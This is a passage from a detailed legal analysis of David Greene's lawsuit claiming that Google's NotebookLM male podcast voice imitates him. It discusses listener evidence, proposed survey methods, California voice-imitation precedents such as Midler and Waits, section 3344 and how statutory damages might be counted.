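Some listeners thought of Greene without any prompting. Mike Pesca, who hosts the podcast *The Gist* and worked with Greene at NPR, told the Post that his immediate reaction to NotebookLM was "That's David Greene." He assumed Google had deliberately trained the tool on Greene's voice and paid him. Pesca is an unusually skilled listener, since one of his hobbies is identifying the actors and celebrities speaking in television commercials.

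In December 2024, more than a year before the lawsuit, a second listener, Jerome Socolovsky, wrote an essay for Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, about whether NotebookLM could replace human reporters. He gave it interviews he had recorded in Spain about a children's running of the bulls. He wrote that one of the hosts in the resulting podcast "sounded eerily like former 'Morning Edition' host David Greene", and later called the voice "the David Greene imposter". The lawsuit could not have influenced his reaction, which makes it more valuable than one from after February 2026. He did not match the female host's voice to a colleague, describing it only as "indeterminate".

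Socolovsky, however, is NPR's audio journalism trainer, and his book on radio reporting draws on more than 80 interviews with NPR staff. Greene quotes him accurately in the complaint but introduces him only as "another publication" and credits the essay to a different author, with a different title and an October date. A reader of the complaint would not learn that he works for Greene's former employer and knows its voices professionally.

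Greene places the essay next to the WIT review, which he offers as an example of a reviewer who compared the host to him. The passage he quotes does not mention him, only the typical NPR style, which many people share. (The complaint also dates this review to January 10, 2024, eight months before Audio Overviews came out. It may be a misreading of October 1, written with the day first.)

The two reviews are compatible. A listener who knows public radio mainly as a style might hear that style, while someone who works with its hosts might hear the host who comes closest. But if most people react like the WIT reviewer, the male voice uses a manner of speaking that Greene does not own, whereas if many react like Socolovsky, it points to Greene himself.

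The Post found other users who had suggested a resemblance to Leo Laporte, a former technology podcaster, or to *Armchair Expert*, a comedy podcast that Dax Shepard hosts with Monica Padman. After the Post published its story, people argued about the resemblance to Greene on the technology forum Hacker News, in a thread that includes comments by hinkley, hippo22 and binarynate (2026). One person who had listened to Greene on NPR for years heard the similarity. Another, who had spent tens of hours with NotebookLM, thought the voices were not even close. Several thought the male host had a higher voice than Greene, while one noticed that both pronounced the final "s" in "this" in a similar way. A sound engineer with 30 years' experience thought it was a generic radio voice, the kind that stations choose because few listeners find it annoying.

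One commenter in the thread was sure he had heard Chris Fisher, a Jupiter Broadcasting podcast host he had followed for 20 years. The commenter said Fisher's voice broke into a conversation between the two usual hosts and then disappeared, which sounds more like the stray "third voice" that Google warns about than the default male host. If the commenter is right, NotebookLM can sometimes produce a recognizable person's voice by accident. That would make it more plausible that podcasts were in the training data, but it would not explain why the default voice sounds like Greene.

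The competing names weaken the claim that the voice can only be Greene's, but not by much, because nobody has counted how many people named each man. If 50 independent listeners had named Greene and two had named Laporte, the disagreement would hardly matter. Laporte, Shepard and Fisher would also be useful controls for the software comparison. If all three scored about 0.6 against the male host, Greene's scores would be much weaker evidence. If they scored 0.2, his case for a specific resemblance would be much stronger.

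Exhibit 1 of the complaint collects social media posts by users who compared the voice to Greene's. Greene's side chose the posts because they made that comparison, so they do not show how many users heard someone else or no one in particular. The emails from his friends have the same problem, because friends who heard no resemblance would have had little reason to write.

### Familiar voices and suggestion

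People are generally much better at recognizing voices they know well than at telling strangers' voices apart. Greene's former colleagues are therefore better judges of whether the male host sounds like him than someone who compares two clips without knowing his voice. But Greene also alleges that "ordinary listeners" believed they were hearing him. The listeners known by name so far come largely from his own profession, and their reactions do not show how common this belief is among the general public, or even among people who heard him on *Morning Edition*.

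Anyone who has followed the news will also find it hard to judge the voice impartially, because listeners who already have a name in mind tend to notice the features that fit it. In February 2026, Fadel told NPR's audience that Greene thought he had heard his own voice, and then played a clip of the NotebookLM hosts. She then added, "Just to be clear, that is not David." The Hacker News commenters also had Greene's name in mind, and some of them compared the male host with a clip of Greene being interviewed, when he may speak differently than he does as a host.

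Greene's own audio exhibits are not neutral either, because his side made them by uploading two episodes of *Left, Right & Center* to NotebookLM and having the AI hosts discuss them. Each pair of clips therefore covers the same subject, and the AI script may repeat phrases from Greene's show. One of his lawyers, Joshua Michelangelo Stein, has encouraged people to listen to the examples and judge the resemblance. The examples would be a fairer test if the AI hosts were discussing something unrelated to Greene's work.

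Beyond the sound of the voice, Greene told Fadel that he recognized "little phrases" and the way the host stressed words and put a question together. Some of these traits could come from the script or from a second speaker's delivery. Public radio hosts also learn many of the same habits, and Greene picked up his own conversational manner from a mentor at NPR.

### A survey that could separate the voice from the style

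A blind survey could measure how far people recognize Greene himself and how far they recognize public radio. Researchers would need to survey both regular public radio listeners from Greene's years on *Morning Edition* and adults in general, excluding anyone who had heard about the lawsuit. The first group's answers would show whether people who knew Greene's voice recognize it, and the second group's would show how widely it is known.

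Each person would hear one short clip and answer an open question: "Does this voice remind you of anyone, and if so, whom?" Greene's name should not appear until everyone has answered. The clips would use the same new script on a neutral subject, at the same volume and sound quality, and would include:

- the male host voice as it was in the fall of 2024;
- Greene himself, to find out how many people can recognize him from a short clip;
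- the actor Google hired, in his normal voice and as he sounded in the recording sessions;
- other men of similar age and pitch who speak in a public radio style, including some of those whom listeners have named.

The last group is the control. Suppose 400 regular listeners hear the male host and 30% of them name Greene, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If only 3% name him for the control voices, the 27-point difference is strong evidence that something about the male host's voice makes people think of him. If 25% name him for the controls too, most of them are probably responding to the style, and Greene is the public radio host who comes to mind first. The 30% is also very high if only 35% recognize Greene in the clip of his own voice.

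The researchers could separate voice and style more directly with four synthetic clips. Each would pair the voice of the male host or an unrelated man with either a conversational public radio delivery or the flat delivery of someone reading a manual. If listeners name Greene when they hear the host's voice in either delivery, they are recognizing the voice. If they name him for either man as long as the delivery is conversational, they are recognizing the style. If they name him only when the host's voice is paired with the conversational delivery, the result would be harder to interpret, since Greene's claim covers his cadence and mannerisms as well as his tone.

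In a second part, other listeners would hear pairs of clips and judge whether the same person was speaking. The pairs would match a recording of Greene with another recording of him, with the male host, or with another radio man as a control. This would measure how often listeners are wrong, which the anecdotes don't. If listeners heard the same person in 60% of the pairs with the host and 55% of the pairs with other radio men, their judgment would be of little use to Greene. If the second figure were 10%, it would help him a good deal.

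## When California law forbids imitating a well-known voice

California has no general rule against sounding like someone else, so a survey showing that most listeners hear Greene in the male host would not be enough for him to win the case. His common-law claim is that Google took his identity and used it for its own benefit.

California courts usually break such a claim into four elements, which a state appeals court listed in 1983 in Clint Eastwood's suit against the *National Enquirer*. The plaintiff must show that the defendant used his identity, that it did so to its own advantage, that he did not consent, and that the use harmed him. Nobody claims that Greene consented, and he alleges harm to his shows and his chances of licensing his voice. The first element is harder to show, because hiring someone who sounds like a man is less obviously a use of his identity than printing his photograph.

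The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, dealt with this problem in two cases about advertisers who hired singers to imitate other singers. These decisions are influential in Santa Clara County, but a California state judge does not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

### Bette Midler and the Ford commercials

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made nineteen television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury division, with hit songs from the 1970s meant to remind young professionals of college. The agency wanted the original singers but hired sound-alikes for the ten songs where it could not get them. According to Judge John Noonan's opinion in *Midler v. Ford Motor Company* (1988), the agency called Bette Midler's manager, who asked whether this was for a commercial and then said, "We are not interested."

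The agency turned to Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years. It played her Midler's 1973 recording of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". She did it well enough that many of her own friends thought Midler was singing.

Young & Rubicam had a license for the song, and the commercial did not show or name Midler. The trial judge said the defendants had acted like "the average thief" but found no law against what they did, and ruled for them without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Noonan wrote that to impersonate Midler's voice "is to pirate her identity," and asked why the agency would have approached her, and then hired and coached an imitator, if it did not value her voice.

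Noonan held that a company commits a tort, or civil wrong, in California if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He said that not every imitation in an advertisement would qualify. He also decided that section 3344 did not help Midler and that copyright law did not block her claim.

Before the trial in 1989, the district judge ruled for Midler on every element except deliberate imitation, causation and damages. The jury found for her on those and awarded her $400,000. She had asked for $2.5 million from the agency and $10 million from Ford, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992). The Supreme Court declined to hear the agency's appeal, which left the award in place without endorsing the rule, so "upholds" in the headline is an overstatement.

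### Tom Waits and the Doritos commercial

The second case began three months after the first decision. Frito-Lay's agency, Tracy-Locke, had based a radio commercial for SalsaRio Doritos on "Step Right Up", a 1976 Tom Waits song that makes fun of advertising. Waits had said publicly that musicians should not do commercials. Judge Boochever described the casting in detail in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992).

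The agency first tried a singer with a deep, bluesy voice, but executives at both companies disliked the result. It then auditioned Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent more than ten years perfecting a Waits imitation in his band. The resemblance surprised the creative team. The musical director warned Carter that he probably wouldn't get the job because sounding so much like Waits could cause legal trouble, but the agency hired him.

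At the recording session, the executive producer became nervous and asked Carter to "back off" the imitation. Neither the client nor the creative team liked the result, so the producer recorded another singer as a precaution. On the day of release, a Tracy-Locke vice president spoke to the agency's lawyer for ten minutes, but told him only that the commercial had the same feeling as Waits's music. The lawyer saw a risk of a lawsuit but thought Waits would lose, because nobody owns a musical style. The agency promised to indemnify Frito-Lay if Waits sued and recommended Carter's version, which more than 250 stations played.

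The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the imitation: $100,000 for what his services would have cost, $200,000 for his distress, and $75,000 for damage to his reputation and future earnings from publicity. It added $2 million in punitive damages, three-quarters of it against the agency. The Ninth Circuit upheld these awards and struck out only a separate $100,000 for false endorsement under federal trademark law, because that would have paid Waits twice for the same services.

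Midler had received no punitive damages, partly because the court had only just recognized the tort. Tracy-Locke could not argue that the tort was new, because its staff knew about her case when they made the commercial.

### Whether a broadcaster's voice is distinctive

In Waits's trial, the judge told the jury that a voice is distinctive if it differs from other singers' voices and has qualities that identify it with one person. Waits's voice easily met this test. One fan said he sounded "like how you'd sound if you drank a quart of bourbon", then added cigarettes and razor blades to the description. Listeners would probably not describe a *Morning Edition* host's voice in such unusual terms.

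Google's best argument is that much of what Greene claims as his own is a style. In the complaint, Greene lists the male host's "sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms", and elsewhere he mentions his own delivery and "journalistic voice". The defendants in Waits's case wanted the judge to tell the jury that style includes mood, phrasing and timing, and that no singer can own a style. The judge did not use that wording, but he limited the jury to considering Waits's voice, and Waits's own lawyer agreed that anyone may use a style. Many public radio hosts pause, hesitate and chat as Greene does, so this similarity between him and the male host should count for little on its own.

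Google can also point out that both decisions concern professional singers, and that even a famous singer can fail this test. In 1970, the court ruled against Nancy Sinatra, who had sued the tire company Goodyear over a commercial. Boochever described that ruling as a finding that her voice was not unique enough to protect.

Greene's best reply is that Noonan based his rule on ordinary speech. Noonan observed that people recognize a friend on the phone after a few words, and reasoned that this must be even truer of singing. He also discussed a suit by Bert Lahr, who played the Cowardly Lion in *The Wizard of Oz*, over a commercial for the cleaner Lestoil in which an imitator voiced a cartoon duck. In 1962 a federal appeals court in Boston let Lahr proceed on the basis that his delivery was distinctive in pitch, accent, inflection and sounds. That was an unfair competition case from outside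 California, but accent and inflection are close to what Google would call style.

*Plaintiff David L. Greene's Motion to Remand* (2026) cites a more recent case, *Lehrman v. Lovo*, in which two voice actors accused a company of copying their voices for software that narrates podcasts. In 2025, a federal judge in New York let their claim under a state statute go ahead. The case helps Greene because the plaintiffs were speakers, not singers. But the company had allegedly cloned their actual recordings, so the judge did not have to decide how distinctive a voice must be before a sound-alike is illegal.

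There seems to be no good reason to protect singers but not people who talk for a living. A speaking voice should qualify if listeners can distinguish it from similar voices. Whether they can distinguish Greene's is a question of fact that a blind survey could help answer. In Waits's case, the defendants' experts testified that people recognize a voice partly because they expect to hear it. Boochever saw no need for a special jury instruction on this, but Google could still call an expert to testify about it.

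### Whether enough people know it

Greene's case is strongest on whether his voice is widely known. The trial judge in Waits's case told the jury that a voice is widely known if "a large number of people" know it across "a relatively large geographic area". Frito-Lay and its agency wanted a stricter test that excluded singers known only to their own fans or to fans of one kind of music. On appeal, Judge Boochever rejected that test because it would leave out many popular singers who are not superstars. He added that courts can account for differences in fame when they set damages.

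Google could argue that *Morning Edition*'s listeners tuned in for the news, that many could not name the host, and that Greene left the program several years before Audio Overviews came out. These are fair points about how much his voice is worth, but weaker reasons to deny him any protection, since he was on the air nationally for most of a decade. An argument that only public radio fans know him would be close to the one Boochever rejected.

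### How convincing the imitation has to be

The trial judge in Waits's case required an imitation so good that people who knew Waits's voice believed he had performed the commercial. It was not enough that the imitation reminded them of Waits or that they thought the singer sounded like him. Boochever noted that this added a requirement of actual confusion to Noonan's rule, but did not decide whether California law requires it.

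If it does, Greene has a problem that neither singer had. NotebookLM users know the hosts are synthetic, so few of them can believe Greene sat in a studio and talked about their lecture notes. The Poynter essayist who called the host an "imposter" clearly knew it was not Greene. But Greene's colleague asked whether he had licensed his voice, and the podcaster Mike Pesca assumed Google had paid him. With an AI voice, it is probably more sensible to look for this confusion about whether the speaker agreed to the use. Greene also pleads this kind of confusion, alleging that listeners took the host to be him "or associated with him".

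### Whether Google uses the voice to sell

Midler's and Waits's imitators sang in commercials, but the male host is mostly part of the product, and users hear him after they have decided to use NotebookLM. Google can argue that he delivers information and does not endorse anything, and that Noonan's words "in order to sell a product" do not cover every commercial product that contains a voice.

Greene has two answers. First, he alleges that Google did use the voice to advertise, in product demonstrations, promotional blog posts, and YouTube videos about NotebookLM and the Spotify partnership. If so, those uses are close to the ones in the two singers' cases, although a jury would want to know how much of the male host each demonstration, post or video featured.

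Greene's second answer is that the voice is a selling feature. He quotes the founder of Speechify, an app that reads text aloud in voices licensed from celebrities such as Snoop Dogg, as saying that people "build a very strong affinity for the voices they use". Reviewers praised Audio Overviews for how natural the hosts sounded, which shows that realistic voices helped sell NotebookLM, but not that this particular voice did. Greene would have a stronger argument if Google had tested several male voices and found that users preferred this one.

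The broader common-law claim may not require a sale, because the 1983 Eastwood decision covers use of a person's identity to the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise". The Beatles also won a claim over an imitation that was itself the product. The Los Angeles Times reported that they won a $10 million judgment against the company behind *Beatlemania*, a stage show and film with four Beatles impersonators. It would be odd if a company could not imitate a host in a 30-second advertisement but could build the imitation into a product that talks for hours.

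Greene also competes more directly with Google than Midler did with Ford. Noonan rejected Midler's separate unfair competition argument because she did not make television commercials, and one-minute spots would not have reduced demand for her singing. Lahr's case was different because the imitation could have saturated his audience. NotebookLM can produce unlimited podcasts in a voice like Greene's, so Greene's case is closer to Lahr's if people listen to those podcasts instead of Greene's shows.

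### Four ways to end up with a similar actor

Deliberate imitation is likely to be the hardest thing for Greene to prove. Google's statement that it hired and paid a professional actor does not rule it out, because Hedwig and Carter were paid professionals too. Whether the imitation was deliberate depends on why Google chose the actor and what it asked him to do.

| What happened | Closest authority | Likely result if Greene proves the other elements |
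|---|---|---|
| Google told an actor to sound like Greene | Midler's case | Google loses |
| Google picked an actor because he sounds like Greene | Waits's case | Google probably loses |
| Google told an actor only to sound like public radio | The distinction between voice and style in Waits's case | Google probably wins |
| The actor resembles Greene by chance | Noonan's requirement of deliberate imitation | Google wins on the voice-imitation rule |

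If Google told the actor to sound like Greene, Greene's case would be very close to Midler's, even if software later turned the actor's recordings into a synthetic voice. In federal court, Google argued that the claims "look nothing like" Midler's because a human did the imitating in her case. Judge Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, writing that Midler's case concerns voice imitation in general, though he was deciding only which court should hear the lawsuit. Google has also said publicly that a human supplied the voice, which fits poorly with its argument.

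Google could also have picked the actor because he sounds like Greene, without giving him any instructions about the resemblance. Carter's story shows why this can be enough for liability. The only instruction about his imitation that Boochever reported from the recording session was to tone it down, and the companies were liable because they chose the version that sounded like Waits. The same reasoning could apply if Google recorded several actors without thinking of Greene, then made one actor's voice the default because it sounded like him. Google's best reply would be that Carter was putting on a voice, whereas its actor may have been using his own and so not imitating anyone. Greene would answer that the company did the imitating when it used the resemblance to suggest him.

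If Google asked only for a warm, conversational public radio host, it was asking for a style. Greene would need more evidence, such as clips of his shows in the casting materials or messages in which staff compared the candidates with him. A jury could reasonably decide that Google wanted Greene if his recording was the only example in a request for "public radio", but probably not if the examples were six different hosts. A description of a style may also be misleading. In the Waits case, the agency told its lawyer about the "feeling" of the music but left out that the singer sounded like Waits.

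A chance resemblance should defeat the claim under Noonan's rule, although California common law generally does not excuse a company for using someone's identity by mistake. That principle makes sense when a company prints the wrong person's photograph, since the photograph shows that person whatever the company intended. But a sound-alike's voice belongs to someone else, and the intention to imitate is what connects it to the plaintiff.

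The law is less clear if Google learned of an accidental resemblance later and kept the voice. The Poynter essay appeared more than a year before Greene sued, and he alleges that the voice was still the default when he filed. Keeping a voice after a complaint is not the same as imitating someone. If it were, any celebrity could put a similar-sounding actor out of a job by complaining. But if Google's staff had noticed that people liked the host because he reminded them of Greene, and promoted him more heavily for that reason, the use of the resemblance could have become deliberate.

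Young & Rubicam asked Midler first, through her manager, and a Tracy-Locke producer had once tried to hire Waits for a Diet Coke commercial, so both agencies clearly knew whose voice they were imitating. Greene has no such evidence yet. He writes in the complaint that Google never approached him, which shows that he did not consent but also leaves him without one of the best kinds of proof that Google had him in mind.

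Greene can use the resemblance itself as some evidence of deliberate imitation. In *Midler v. Young & Rubicam Inc* (1991), an unpublished decision upholding Midler's award, the Ninth Circuit counted the similarity of the two recordings as such evidence, along with the choice of her former backup singer, Hedwig. But the jury in that case also heard Hedwig testify about the instructions she was given. Greene will probably need comparable evidence from Google's files or from the actor.

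### Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI's "Sky" voice

A 2024 dispute shows how much casting records can matter. On May 13, OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT that spoke in a voice called Sky. Many people thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

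Johansson said in a public statement that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, which went ahead before they could talk. Her lawyers wrote to OpenAI asking how it had made the voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky within a week of the demonstration but denied that the voice was an imitation.

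The dispute over OpenAI's Sky voice resembled Midler's case in that a company asked a star, the star refused, and a similar voice appeared. But OpenAI said it had received more than 400 submissions from actors in the spring of 2023, chosen five, and recorded them that June and July, before Altman approached Johansson. The Washington Post reviewed casting documents and recordings and reported that they supported this account. The casting call asked for warm, engaging and charismatic voices and did not mention Johansson or *Her*. The Post also found that the actress's natural voice in her first test recordings sounded identical to Sky. She said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

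These records make it unlikely that OpenAI hired the actress as a replacement for Johansson. Someone could still have had *Her* in mind when choosing among the 400, and Altman's post suggests that he welcomed the association by the time of the demonstration. Johansson could have argued that OpenAI exploited the resemblance even if it did not create it. She did not sue, so no court considered the argument. OpenAI did not bring the voice back.

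NPR commissioned researchers at Arizona State University to use software to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, but Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's often scored higher. The study had a much larger control group than the four men in Greene's exhibit, and it shows that a voice can be very similar to a famous one and still belong to someone else.

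Greene's evidence of intent is weaker than Johansson's appeared to be at first, since he can't point to an offer he refused or a post from an executive. But Google has disclosed much less than OpenAI, which described its casting within days. Reporters could check that account against documents. Google's best defense would be similar records, if it has them, showing that it ran an ordinary search and hired an actor who naturally sounds like the male host.

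### The actor's interest in his own voice

The actor Google says it hired is not a party to the lawsuit, but he could lose a good deal if Greene wins. He presumably has the same right as Greene to earn a living with his natural voice. If companies feared a lawsuit whenever an actor sounded like someone famous, they would stop hiring such actors, even though the actors had done nothing wrong. The actress behind Sky told the Post through her agent that the backlash felt personal because she had used her natural voice.

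Neither of the Ninth Circuit's cases involved a performer whose natural voice resembled a celebrity's. Hedwig imitated Midler as closely as she could, and Carter had practiced imitating Waits for a decade, so both could go on singing in their own voices. A closer comparison is a 1984 New York case, in which Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis sued the fashion house Christian Dior over an advertisement featuring a secretary who naturally looked like her. The judge barred the advertisement because Dior had used the secretary to suggest Onassis, but left her free to profit from the resemblance in other settings, such as parties and dramatic works.

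That seems a reasonable model for voices too. The actor should be able to narrate audiobooks, host podcasts and license his voice for AI, as long as the company hiring him is not using him to suggest Greene. If a jury finds that Google used him that way, the judge could limit the remedy to that use. A different default voice, or a clear notice that Greene is not involved, would harm the actor less than the order Greene requests, which would stop all products that rely on data related to Greene. But a notice would do little to address Greene's complaint that the podcasts compete with his own.

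### Free speech and transformative use

Google could also argue that the First Amendment protects Audio Overviews even if the male host does imitate Greene. Noonan wrote that the purpose of using a person's identity is central, and that an "informative or cultural" use is immune while one that merely exploits the person is not. An AI podcast about a scientific paper is informative, but the relevant purpose is that of using Greene's identity, and another voice could explain the paper equally well. Greene similarly argues in the complaint that his case is about marketing a product, not reporting on matters of public interest.

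A news purpose does not always protect a use either. In a 1977 decision that Boochever cited, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that broadcast an entertainer's entire act on the news without his consent. Greene's case is only partly comparable, because he does not allege that NotebookLM replays his programs.

California courts also apply a "transformative use" test, which the state's Supreme Court adopted in 2001 in a case about T-shirts with a drawing of the Three Stooges. The test protects a work that uses a celebrity's likeness as raw material for something new, but not one whose main substance is the likeness. The artist lost because he drew the comedians realistically. Two years later, the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains.

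Google can argue that Audio Overviews contain a lot of new material. The hosts discuss subjects that Greene never covered, in words he never spoke, and the voice is only one element of many. The best precedent for Greene is a 2011 state appeals decision about *Band Hero*, a video game with realistic avatars of the rock band No Doubt. Activision, the game's maker, argued that the game had plenty of other creative content, but the court rejected this defense because the avatars were exact likenesses of the musicians doing what had made them famous. A synthetic Greene hosting a conversational audio program would similarly be doing what he is known for.

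The free-speech defense therefore looks weak if Google deliberately reproduced Greene's voice, but becomes much stronger if he can prove only a shared way of talking. A ruling that gave one broadcaster control over friendly explanations with a few "uhms" would restrict other hosts as well as AI companies, and the rule that nobody owns a style already guards against that.

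## What the California statute covers and what Greene could recover

Greene's statutory claim is harder to prove than his common-law claim, but winning it could require Google to pay his legal fees. *Civil Code section 3344* applies to anyone who "knowingly uses another's name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" in products, or to advertise or sell them, without that person's prior consent. The plaintiff must prove everything the common-law claim requires, plus a knowing use and a direct connection between that use and the defendant's commercial purpose. The US District Court for the Central District of California listed these elements in *Del Amo v. Baccash et al* (2008), a case about models' photographs on adult websites.

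### What Google has to have known

In the complaint, Greene argues that a company of Google's size in AI is "undoubtedly familiar" with his rights. But Google could know that broadcasters have rights in their voices without knowing that a particular file contains Greene's. If an engineer chose a clip of him to set the male host voice, Google used his voice knowingly. If software gathered his shows along with hundreds of thousands of hours of other speech, perhaps nobody at Google knew they were there. Greene would then have to argue that a company that collects speech indiscriminately knows it is using every voice it collects. Hervey and Buckley, in *The Sound of a Lawsuit*, a podcast from their law firm, expect the training data and "knowing use" to be key to the case.

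Google has known about Greene's objection at least since he served the complaint in February 2026. But Google disputes whose voice it is, so knowing about the objection does not mean it has knowingly used his voice since then. The lawsuit would matter more to that question if Google then checked its files, found that his recordings had determined how the voice sounds, and kept using it.

### Why an imitation may fall outside the statute

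In Bette Midler's case, Judge Noonan held that section 3344 did not help her because the voice in the Ford commercial belonged to Ula Hedwig, the backup singer who imitated her. He also read "likeness" to mean a visual image, not a vocal imitation. Midler could still sue under the common law because the statute's remedies are cumulative, meaning that they add to other legal remedies.

If the state judge follows Noonan, Greene probably can't win under section 3344 without proving that Google used recordings of him. His common-law claim can succeed if Google deliberately imitated him, even if it used no recordings.

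| How the male host came to sound like Greene | Section 3344 claim | Common-law claim |
|---|---|---|
| Google set the voice with Greene's recordings | Possible, if synthetic speech counts as his voice | Strong |
| Greene was in the general training data, but another person's recordings set the voice | Weak | Depends on why Google chose the other person |
| Google chose or directed an actor to imitate Greene | Fails on Noonan's reading | Strong |
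| The actor resembles Greene by chance | Fails on Noonan's reading | Probably fails |

Greene's wording does not help him here. In the statutory count, he accuses Google of making "a Greene-like voice" the default, a phrase that suggests an imitation. A few paragraphs later he calls the voice a "digital replica" of his own, which fits the statute better.

Greene's success in federal court could also weaken his claim under section 3344. Judge Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Greene's claims as equivalent to Midler's, with AI in place of the human imitator. The comparison helped Greene return to state court, but Midler lost on section 3344. Breyer relied on her case only for its treatment of copyright and did not discuss that loss.

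Coats reported that the state judge overruled Google's demurrer in October. The judge did not have to resolve the problem at that stage, because Greene alleges that Google used his actual recordings. The judge is also free to disagree with Noonan.

### Whether cloned speech is the speaker's own voice

Even if Google used Greene's recordings to create the voice, it can argue that the output is not his voice. A recording preserves sounds a person made, but Greene never spoke the sentences in a NotebookLM podcast. Hedwig also learned her imitation from a recording, and the result was still her own voice. Google could argue that its software does the same thing by calculation.

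Google could also argue that "voice" in section 3344 doesn't cover simulations, because California legislators have used different words for them. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a bill that defines a "digital replica" as a simulation of a person's voice or likeness, and treats section 3344 separately as existing law. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to these laws, the state also revised its statute on dead people's publicity rights in 2025 to deal with digital replicas. These changes might seem unnecessary if "voice" already covered simulations, but legislators often pass laws to remove doubt, so the changes are weak evidence of what the older statute means.

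Greene can rely on the words "in any manner", which suggest a broad reading of "uses". Like a voice model, an MP3 player rebuilds a voice from stored numbers, and a company that played an MP3 of Greene in a commercial would clearly be using his voice. Noonan rejected Midler's claim under the statute because the voice belonged to another person, but a clone made only from Greene's recordings involves no other person's voice. It would be strange if a company were liable for playing ten seconds of Greene but not for using the same ten seconds to generate unlimited speech. In the New York case over cloned voice actors, the judge allowed the claim under a statute that also lists "voice", although, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), the AI voices "mimicked—but did not reproduce—the originals".

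Greene seems to have the better argument if his recordings alone determined the voice, but a much weaker one if they were only part of the general training data. If training on a person's speech were enough for a claim, everyone in the training data could sue, including people who sound nothing like either host. With 100,000 speakers, the minimum awards alone would come to $75 million. A judge would probably want the person to be recognizable in the output. The statute requires the person in a photograph to be "readily identifiable" but has no similar test for voices.

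### Products, advertising and consent

The statute covers use "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", and use to advertise or sell products, merchandise, goods or services. The word "services" appears only in the advertising part. Google could therefore argue that NotebookLM is an online service and that a voice inside it is not "in" a product. This argument may not succeed, because Google described NotebookLM as an AI "product" in its notice of removal.

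Greene can also use the advertising part of the statute, since he alleges that Google promoted NotebookLM with the male host. He would have to show a direct connection between the voice and the promotion. In the Del Amo case, the website owners argued that the law required more than a direct connection, but the judge refused to change his ruling.

The statute exempts uses in connection with news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. Some Audio Overviews are about the news, but many are about lecture notes or company reports, and Google sets the default voice before it knows what the user will upload. The exemption therefore seems a poor fit for Google's choice of voice.

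The person whose voice is used must consent. If Google licensed Greene's recordings from a broadcaster, that would not necessarily mean he had consented. His old contracts might have let the broadcaster license his voice, so his lawyers will need to check them if the recordings turn up in Google's files.

### Unfair competition and unjust enrichment

California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws, so here it largely repeats the publicity claims. Greene also alleges fraud, saying that Google described the AI hosts and its "publicly available" training data without disclosing that it had engineered the male voice to imitate him. He would need to show that this was likely to mislead users, and it is unclear how many of them cared where the voice came from.

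Greene could recover little money on this claim. To sue, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the only remedies are an injunction and restitution, the return of what the defendant took. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that restitution under this law does not include profits in which the plaintiff had no ownership interest. Greene asks for "restitutionary and non-restitutionary" disgorgement, or surrender of profits, but he never owned NotebookLM's subscription revenue.

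An unjust enrichment claim is based on what Google gained, which could help Greene if he cannot identify a deal he lost. But California appeals courts disagree about whether it is a separate claim, and many treat it as a request for restitution that depends on some other wrong. If Google lawfully hired an actor who happens to sound like Greene, its gains are not unjust. If Greene wins on section 3344, he can already claim Google's profits under that statute, and he can't collect them twice.

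### One minimum award or a million

Under section 3344, a successful plaintiff gets his actual damages or $750, whichever is greater. Greene wants statutory damages "per generated podcast". One million podcasts at $750 each would come to $750 million, about 18 hours of Alphabet's revenue at its early 2025 rate. He alleges that users have made "millions" of podcasts, so his demand could reach billions of dollars.

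A California appeals court rejected this way of counting in *Miller v. Collectors Universe, Inc* (Ikola, 2008). Collectors Universe, a company that authenticates autographs, had listed William Miller on certificates as one of its experts without his consent. The jury counted 14,060 certificates, and Miller asked for $750 for each, or $10,545,000. The court held that he could get only one award of $750.

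Justice Ikola found that the statute's wording could support either side, so he looked at why the legislature had created a minimum award. The legislature passed the law in 1971, with a minimum of $300, to help ordinary people whose names had no market value and who suffered mainly distress. Miller suffered that injury when the company issued the first certificate without his consent. The later certificates were part of the same plan to present him as a member of its expert panel, so he had one claim and could get only one minimum award.

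This reasoning fits Greene's case closely. Greene could argue that every podcast has different content, but Miller's certificates differed too, since each had its own serial number and covered a separate item for a separate customer. Ikola agreed that the certificates were not copies of a single publication, as copies of a newspaper issue are, and still allowed only one award. Ikola also wrote that a person whose name has commercial value should prove actual damages, a description that fits Greene better than Miller. A published decision of the state's appeals court binds the trial judge in Santa Clara unless another appeals court has ruled differently.

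Greene's best counterexample is the Del Amo case. Judge Philip Gutierrez awarded $750 for each of 14 photographs, or $10,500 in total, because each was a different representation of a model. But he treated Miller's name as one representation that the company had used many times. The male host is also one voice that Google uses many times, so even this approach gives Greene little. At most he might claim a separate award for each distinct version or campaign.

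| How the court counts | Number of awards | Statutory damages |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole scheme, as in Miller's case | 1 | $750 |
| One for each distinct version or campaign (assuming five) | 5 | $3,750 |
| One for each podcast (assuming one million) | 1,000,000 | $750 million |

Miller relied on an early ruling in his favor, so he dropped his common-law claim and his request for punitive damages and did not try to prove actual damages. The appeals court let him choose between accepting a judgment and a new trial, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Miller v. Collectors Universe, Inc* (2008). Greene has kept open the options Miller gave up, which is sensible because Ikola noted that the number of uses may still affect actual and punitive damages.

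### What a license for the voice might cost

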